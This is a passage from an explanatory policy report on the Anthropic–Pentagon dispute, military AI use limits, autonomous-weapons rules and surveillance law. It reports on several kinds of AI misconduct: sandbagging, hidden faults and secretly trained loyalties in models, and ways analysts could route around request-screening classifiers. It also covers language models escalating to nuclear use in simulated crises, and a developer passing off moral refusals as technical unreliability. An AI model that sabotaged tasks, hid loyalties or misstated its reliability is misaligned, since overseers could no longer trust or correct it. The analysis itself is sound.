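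In August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that the company didn't meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling allowed the department to choose another supplier, but not to impose the wider penalties.

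The department kept treating Anthropic as a risk after that ruling, which it could do because the second designation remained in force. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Michael saying that the company was still designated.

*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. The majority found no breach of the 2018 law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge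 Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

#### Could Anthropic sabotage its own model?

The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about whether the department's fear was believable. Michael initially warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In the California case, the government later stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a fault in a future version.

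A hidden fault is technically possible, as OpenAI's sandbagging test of GPT-6 Astra suggests, but this is a risk with any developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The department had to show that Anthropic was more likely than its rivals to plant a fault. The department's main evidence was that Anthropic had insisted on its limits and argued for them in public, which seems weak support for a charge of future sabotage. But judges often defer to the government's predictions about national security. In April the D.C. Circuit had stressed that it was reluctant to manage how the department bought AI during an active military conflict.

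OpenAI's agreement also makes the department's position harder to understand. OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, so it could interrupt the department's work in a way that Anthropic couldn't. The department evidently accepted that risk from a supplier it trusted.

#### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, as *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) sets out the legal argument that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision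 leaves other contractors uncertain about what might get them excluded.

The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case and still rule against Anthropic.

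Until the court acts, the department can keep Claude out of defence work. The September ruling concerned only the second designation, so it didn't reinstate the government-wide ban or the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

Even if Anthropic won completely, the department wouldn't have to buy Claude. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes a June presidential memorandum ordering defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor, so selling a model through a partner may not protect a developer that insists on use limits.

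### Four test cases

The table applies the published terms to four uses. The last column shows what a contract with any supplier, including Google or xAI, would allow if the department's standard clause were its only limit.

| Use | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI's published terms | "Any lawful use" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising foreign intercepts that contain citizens' messages | Allowed | Allowed for a defined foreign intelligence purpose, but the NSA needs a new agreement | Allowed if lawful |
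| Analysing purchased location data to track Americans | Forbidden on a mass scale | Forbidden if deliberate | Allowed if lawful |
| Missile defence that must act in seconds | Forbidden if it involves no human; unclear if someone activates it beforehand | Allowed where no rule requires human control, but only from the cloud | Allowed if lawful |
| Target lists that a person approves in under a minute | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |

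#### Foreign intercepts

Suppose a military command has lawfully intercepted 10,000 messages from a foreign arms network, including 300 written by Americans. Summarising the messages is foreign intelligence work, which Anthropic and OpenAI both allow. If an analyst then asks for everything that one of the Americans wrote, OpenAI's ban on deliberately monitoring Americans probably covers the request, because the ban has no minimum number of people. Anthropic's limit on "mass" surveillance probably doesn't, because the request concerns only one person.

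OpenAI's classifiers could flag the second request for its cleared staff to examine. But a name or phone number often doesn't reveal someone's nationality, so many such requests would look like ordinary intelligence work. Anthropic couldn't see the request.

#### Purchased location data

OpenAI's March clause addresses the practice that worried Amodei. It would forbid an agency from buying phone records to identify everyone who attended a protest. Under "any lawful use" alone, the agency could do this unless a law prohibited it.

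The terms are less clear when Americans are not the intended targets. To find one foreign spy, an agency might search the movements of a million phones near an American naval base. Anthropic supports counterintelligence, but a search on this scale looks like the mass surveillance it forbids. The department could tell OpenAI that it was looking for a foreigner and did not intend to monitor Americans, although the search would examine their movements too.

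OpenAI could probably detect an analyst who uploaded a million location records to its model. But the analyst could instead ask the model for a short program that sorts location records by place and time. The program could then search all the records without using the model again, and a classifier would have only a routine programming request to check. To enforce the limit, OpenAI would need a right to inspect what the department did with the program, and its published terms don't include one.

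#### Missile defence

Suppose radar detects a missile 40 seconds before impact, and an interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach it. That leaves 15 seconds to decide whether to fire, which is too short for a careful human review. An officer could instead switch the system on beforehand, knowing that it would fire at incoming missiles. Under Amodei's definition, a fully autonomous weapon takes humans out of the loop "entirely", so the company and the department could reasonably disagree about whether this officer is still in the loop. The district court's summary of the limit refers to "lethal autonomous warfare", which may not cover shooting down an unmanned missile.

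OpenAI argues that its cloud-only arrangement rules out fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model running on a computer in or near them. The argument is persuasive for a drone that may lose its radio link, but less so for missile defence, where ground stations can have a fast and reliable connection to a server.

Blocking requests during an attack could also cost lives, because nobody would have time to correct the error if a classifier mistakenly stopped a legitimate interception. A company that wants to prevent this use would therefore need to refuse it before the system entered service.

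#### Fast approval of targets

An officer who spends 50 seconds on each target can approve a list of 120 in 100 minutes. If checking the images and intelligence behind each target takes ten minutes, a proper review of the same list takes 20 hours. A person still approves each target in the faster process, so it doesn't meet Anthropic's definition of a fully autonomous weapon. OpenAI forbids the model to take over high-stakes decisions that require human approval, but an officer who clicks "approve" has formally made the decision. Neither company's published terms set a minimum review time or require the reviewer to look at the evidence.

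A classifier can detect a request to rank targets, but officers may approve the targets later in different software. To tell whether officers actually review them, a company would need to see how long they spend on each target and how often they reject one. A low rejection rate could mean that the list is accurate or that officers approve everything. The department could find out which by adding a few targets it knows are wrong and counting how many the officers reject. OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to propose such a test, but the company's published terms don't give them a right to demand one.

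## Who should decide military and intelligence uses

Government rules could fill some of the gaps that company terms leave, but in 2026 President Trump rescinded one of the main American documents and ordered the Defense Department to rewrite another.

### American rules and which still apply

| Document | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | Sets the "human judgment" standard and a review process for autonomous weapons | Apparently still in force; a presidential order to update it fell due in early September, but no new text is publicly known |
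| National security AI framework (October 2024) | Listed uses of AI that agencies must not pursue | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| Defence AI strategy (January 2026) | Puts speed first and requires "any lawful use" contracts | In force |
| National security memorandum NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Replaces the 2024 policy and tells agencies to stop suppliers from disabling AI systems | In force |
| Senate committee's defence bill (June 2026) | Would define human judgment and ban AI launch decisions for nuclear weapons | Binding only if Congress keeps it in the final act |

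The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it doesn't ban them or require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

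Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must end the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing.

The rule has important exemptions. A supervised system that defends a staffed base against incoming missiles does not need the senior review if it targets only objects, not people. The directive does not cover cyber operations or systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover software that only ranks targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer approves every one.

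Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points to another weakness. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but the military classes them as semi-autonomous because its doctrine and policy keep a person involved. A change of orders could make such a weapon autonomous without any change to its hardware.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the latest version had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities left over from 2012. The main ambiguity is the word "appropriate". Its flexibility makes sense in a policy that covers both a ship's missile defences and a drone hunting for vehicles, but it gives an outside reviewer almost nothing to check.

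#### What the June memorandum changed

The 2024 framework accompanied Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, and from removing human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which evidently includes the framework.

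Some of the uses banned by the framework are still illegal or contrary to policy for other reasons. Tracking people purely for their speech may violate the First Amendment. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires human action. But an official could apply the framework's list without waiting for a court to rule. NSPM-11 instead forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", so it adds little where existing law does not already restrict surveillance.

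Privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* criticizes the memorandum for telling agencies little about how to protect civil liberties. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets it as ordering agencies to drop AI companies that want to limit government use. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considers the memorandum alongside the executive order on model security and sees a more cautious administration. The text supports both readings, since it requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" but also tells agencies to get the newest models to their staff without delay. Part of the answer may be in a classified annex.

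One clause that could affect OpenAI as well as Anthropic requires agencies to make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". OpenAI runs classifiers that can block the department's requests. This arrangement is acceptable if the approval condition applies to the whole list, because the department agreed to it. If the condition applies only to modifying a system, the clause seems to forbid OpenAI's power to block requests.

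NSPM-11 also required the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego protested within a week, asking Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would reduce the risks of a revision that shortened testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes Gallego's warning about friendly fire and civilian harm.

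#### Speed as policy

In Hegseth's January strategy, the Department of War (2026) says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also plans to use AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). It says it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

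The strategy also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so on its face the board could waive the testing it requires. To keep such decisions visible, U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver of the directive or its successor, and to give the reasons.

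#### What Congress might add

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the "human judgment" standard into law and spell out what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record how it selected targets, and the department would log failures and near misses.

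The records would be more useful than another definition of "appropriate". After a strike on the wrong building, an investigator could see what the system recommended and how long the operator took to agree. But the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the testing office that would enforce much of this.

The committee would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. It did least about domestic surveillance, the use that most divided Anthropic from the department, because its protections are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The bill also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

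### Allies and international bodies

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, identifies three different policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners. The American formula is "appropriate levels of human judgment". Britain's 2022 defence AI policy refers to "context-appropriate human involvement" and rejects weapons that would operate without it. NATO's 2021 principles ask members to use AI lawfully, keep people accountable and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

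These formulas let allies fight together without agreeing on details. A British and an American officer could both defend switching on a missile-defence battery in advance. But they might disagree about a drone that searches a valley for an hour and picks its own targets, and neither formula would settle the disagreement.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't help settle who should decide military and intelligence uses, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used. A developer that sells one general-purpose model to both banks and armies must still meet the Act's obligations for the model it offers on the European market, but the Act doesn't regulate how the army uses it.

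Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has called for new binding law on autonomous weapons. It would ban those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the targets, where and how long the weapons operate, and the situations in which forces may use them. These rules could allow an anti-missile battery but would prohibit a drone that selected individual fighters, however accurate it was.

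In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Red Cross asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The General Assembly backed further talks in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3. The United States voted for that resolution but against a similar one a year later. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and groups want to regulate or ban these weapons on ethical grounds. But General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and the states most able to build the weapons have the least reason to accept a treaty that their rivals might ignore.

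### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The clearest claim that they agreed on military AI comes from a television interview Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

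Taken literally, the first of those promises would cover a missile-defense battery that fires automatically, but the other two would not. All three are easy to satisfy. For example, a general who orders an offensive is a human involved in a major operation, even if software then chooses every target.

The Chinese account also differs. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but does not call this an agreement or mention military use. Xinhua's Chinese-language account does not mention military use either, though it adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence".

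Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, suggests that the two men were far apart on wider rules. A November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi was firmer, because both governments published the leaders' statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

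Better crisis communication between governments is a narrower step that may prove more useful. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. If an autonomous drone strayed across a border, a working telephone line would help even if neither side trusted the other's definition of human control.

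### Are commercial models fit for targeting?

*Mind the Gap*, an October 2024 paper by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, is the strongest academic criticism of the January strategy, although it predates the strategy. It argued that the debate about AI and weapons of mass destruction had drawn attention away from armies' existing use of AI to gather intelligence, watch people and pick targets. Companies were testing whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, but there was no comparable scrutiny of whether a model might put the wrong name on a target list.

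In their 2024 paper "Mind the Gap", Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker objected to using commercial AI models for military and intelligence work on grounds of security and proliferation. Developers train these models on huge amounts of internet material, which an adversary can contaminate, so a military that builds on one inherits weaknesses it didn't create and may be unable to find. The training data also contains personal information that can help with surveillance and targeting. Anyone who gets access to the model gets some of that help, and the developer can't reliably remove the information afterwards. The paper concludes that it may be necessary to keep military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

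Khlaaf and West argued in 2025 that AI developers had weakened the idea of acceptable risk. Engineers in nuclear power or aviation must show that a system meets a fixed safety standard before anyone relies on it. In defence AI, the claim that a rival will develop the technology first can replace that demonstration.

Their security argument is hard to rebut for models trained on the open internet. Proliferation is a weaker reason for a government to abstain, because its adversaries can use open-weight models whether or not its own forces do. Purpose-built military systems can also be unreliable, so a fair test would compare a model with whatever the officer would otherwise rely on, which may be a tired analyst.

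Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces 120 targets and six of them, or 5 per cent, are wrong. If officers catch five of the mistakes when they spend ten minutes on each target but only two when they spend 50 seconds, the faster review leaves four mistakes instead of one. To get back down to one with the faster review, the department would need a model with an error rate of 1.25 per cent, a quarter of the original. It can't know whether its model is accurate enough for the faster review unless it measures both the model's errors and how many of them its officers catch.

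Tests of how models behave in crises give another reason for care. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises with newer ones in early 2026, and nearly every game included the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Neither study predicts what a model would advise in a real crisis, because a model in a simulation may treat nuclear weapons as game pieces. The results do make it difficult to argue that models become more restrained as their general ability improves.

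#### The case for moving faster

Supporters of faster adoption start with how many people the work takes now. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used an AI-assisted targeting system in a series of exercises. In 2024 she reported that about 20 people could match the output of a targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Fewer staff can mean a smaller headquarters for an enemy to hit and more time for the remaining people to think. But the comparison measures output, and an exercise can't establish how many of the targets would have been right in a war.

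In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) relay Under Secretary Emil Michael's view that his department has historically under-deployed AI and now needs to give its whole workforce access to it.

Many academics on this side want conditions attached. In 2025 Probasco, Helen Toner and colleagues recommended that commanders use AI to support decisions, but only in the circumstances it had been tested for and with operators who knew its limits. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who helped run autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden, has long argued that the military should adopt AI sooner and that good testing makes this easier. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he describes NSPM-11 as "all about trust". If officers won't use tools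 they distrust, the Senate committee's test records and incident log would help the department adopt AI, and a board that waives testing could slow adoption.

### The law on surveillance

Amodei's objection to domestic surveillance depends on the legal claim that agencies can buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Legal scholars broadly agree that this gap exists, but they disagree about whether courts will close it.

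In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. The case concerned compelled disclosure, and Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, argued in 2021 that the ruling leaves the government free to buy such records from a willing seller. Others think that a court worried about the power of location data shouldn't care whether the police paid for it. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the point, so agencies can keep buying the records.

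A report to the US Director of National Intelligence, declassified in 2023, warned that commercially available data covered nearly everyone and could reveal things that agencies could once learn only through targeted collection. The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to stop agencies from buying certain data without a warrant, but the Senate didn't pass the bill.

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor who once advised the National Security Council, describes how AI can make national security work harder to oversee. The work is already hidden from the public, and AI systems are hard even for their users to understand, so the congressional committees and inspectors general who are supposed to catch abuses may not know what to ask. Courts can't rule on a search that nobody outside the agency knows about. A surveillance law may therefore need to require records and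 independent audits as well as warrants.

### AI and seizures of power

A ruler who wants to stay in office illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and sometimes enough of them have refused that the attempt failed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might refuse.

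They describe three ways it could happen. A head of state could openly order AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone inside a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would then spread through the government as officials adopted the model for other uses. Or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities, such as cyber offence and strategic planning, for itself.

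This work gives reasons to fear both sides in the argument over use limits. A company that can refuse an unlawful order is one more obstacle to a president who gives one. But the same company may have the best opportunity to plant a secret loyalty in its models, and its chief executive is not accountable to voters. Davidson and colleagues therefore want outsiders to audit models for secret loyalties and several institutions to share access to the strongest capabilities.

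*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, offers a possible standard. It proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them, much as a soldier must refuse a plainly illegal command. A government that believes in "any lawful use" should find this easier to accept than a company's own list of prohibited uses. But legality can be harder for an agent to judge than it is for a soldier ordered to shoot prisoners. An agent asked to analyse a database, for example, might have to work out whether a secret court had approved it. The duty to refuse would work best for flagrantly illegal orders, which are the ones that matter most in a coup.

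These concerns hold even if a coup is unlikely. The evidence for such scenarios is mostly analogy with past coups, since no one has yet used AI in this way. But a government that replaces soldiers and analysts with models loses people who could refuse its orders, whether or not it intends harm, and would find that check hard to restore once a crisis had begun.

### Must companies allow every lawful use?

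The White House memorandum attributes public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process. This supports the argument that companies should leave lawful uses to the government rather than set their own limits, because elected governments decide how a country uses force and gathers intelligence, and a company that forbids a lawful use replaces their decision with its own. Such a limit may also deny help to people who depend on the model in an operation.

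#### Elected governments decide

Hardly anyone in this debate wants Anthropic or OpenAI to set military strategy. But a use can be lawful without elected representatives having considered and approved it, sometimes because they wrote the law before the use was possible.

In the purchased location data example, if an analyst needs two hours to identify the owner of one phone (all numbers here are invented), a million phones would take 2 million hours, or a full year's work for 1,000 analysts. No agency would spend that on people it had no reason to suspect. If an AI agent does the same work for ten cents a phone, the whole job costs $100,000. The expense that used to protect most people is then gone, without any change in the law.

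Defenders of "any lawful use" can reply that the remedy for an outdated law is a new law, and that legislators sometimes leave a practice legal on purpose. The Senate, for example, did not pass a bill before it on data purchases. A company that treats every failure to legislate as an oversight could impose restrictions that Congress declined to enact. It might then decide that the law is also outdated on border enforcement, or on a war its staff oppose.

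This reply has merit, and it suggests that the argument from legal lag supports only a narrow, published limit while legislators catch up. If Congress openly debated bulk analysis of Americans' movements and authorised it with safeguards, a company could no longer refuse to take part on the grounds that the law was behind, though it could still refuse on grounds of conscience.

#### Private limits displace public decisions

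When a company declines a sale, the government can still act. The department can buy from someone else, adapt an open-weight model or build its own, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to prepare for all of these. On this view, Anthropic doesn't decide American surveillance policy by refusing to support bulk surveillance, just as a printer doesn't decide what people may read by refusing to print a pamphlet.

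An AI company that refuses some military uses is comparable to a printer that declines a job only if the government can go to another supplier. A handful of companies make the most capable models. If they all adopted the same limit, the government would in practice be unable to do something the law allowed, at least until an open-weight model caught up. Refusing a contract at the start is also different from adding a restriction after supplying a model for two years and letting an army build its procedures around it, because by then the government depends on the model.

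The government can reduce its dependence on any one developer by using several suppliers, and Congress can pass a law if it wants the government to have the power to compel one. The Defense Production Act already lets the president put some government orders ahead of private ones. The courts would have to decide whether it could also force a developer to remove a limit from its model. Until Congress or the courts establish such a duty, developers remain free to decline. That freedom means little if the government goes beyond choosing another vendor and punishes a developer by threatening its other business.

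#### Limits endanger operations

A model's refusal in the middle of an attack could lead to deaths, as in the missile-defence case, but mostly because it is unexpected. If the department knows in advance what a model won't do, it can use a different one for that job. This risk is therefore a strong argument against hidden restrictions and exceptions that require a telephone call to an executive, but a much weaker one against terms that both sides settled before the model entered service.

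It also matters whether the company's limit is a policy veto ("We will not help with this") or a warning about the product ("This model is not reliable enough for this"). Amodei's objection to mass surveillance is a veto, while his objection to fully autonomous weapons is mostly a warning. A commander who overrides such a warning doesn't defend democracy against the company, and he risks the model failing, just as exceeding a crane's load limit risks dropping the load.

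The department has two answers when a company says its model is too unreliable for a military use. First, the department can test the model itself under battlefield conditions that the company has never seen, and a commander may reasonably accept an unreliable weapon if the alternative is to have none. Second, a company could pass off a moral objection as a technical one by always finding the model slightly short of the standard.

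Both answers are good reasons to separate warning about a model's failures from deciding whether to use it. A developer should state the conditions in which its model fails, hand over the test results and say what result would change its mind. The department could then repeat the tests and, if it disagreed, go ahead on its own responsibility with a supplier willing to sell on those terms. Anthropic's offer to work with the department on reliability was a step towards this, but a contractual ban still gives the developer a veto, whatever its reasons.

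The argument for unrestricted lawful use therefore holds against a company that wants secret controls or a say in live operations, but not against one that states its terms before the sale and accepts losing the contract. The hardest case is one in which every leading developer refuses the same lawful use. The government's complaint about private power would then be serious, and Congress would be the right body to address it.

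### Positions compared

The company column covers Anthropic's and OpenAI's published defence terms. A supplier whose contract contained only the "any lawful use" clause would add no limits of its own in any row.

| Use | Companies | Governments and international bodies | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Anthropic forbids fully autonomous ones for now, mainly as unreliable; OpenAI forbids directing them where law or policy requires human control | US policy allows them with "appropriate" human judgment and senior review; Britain wants context-appropriate involvement; the Red Cross would ban those that target people | Khlaaf, West and Whittaker would keep commercial models out of targeting; Probasco and Horowitz favour adoption with testing |
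| Domestic surveillance | Anthropic forbids it on a mass scale; OpenAI forbids deliberate tracking, including with purchased data | The US forbids unlawful surveillance and has rescinded the 2024 list of banned uses; the EU's AI Act excludes national security uses | Kerr thinks the Constitution allows data purchases; Deeks warns that secrecy and opaque AI defeat oversight |
| Intelligence analysis | Both allow foreign intelligence work; the NSA needs a new agreement with OpenAI | The US wants the newest models in wide use without delay | Khlaaf and colleagues warn of contaminated training data and exposed personal information; Probasco and Toner support AI as an aid within tested limits |
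| Offensive cyber operations | Anthropic's defence terms permit them; OpenAI's three published exclusions don't mention them | Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, so its review process doesn't apply | Davidson and colleagues fear that a small group could monopolise them |
| Nuclear command | Neither lists it separately; Anthropic's weapons limit would cover a fully automated launch | The US and China affirmed human control in 2024; the Senate committee would ban AI launch decisions but not AI targeting | Rivera and Payne found that models escalated in simulated crises |
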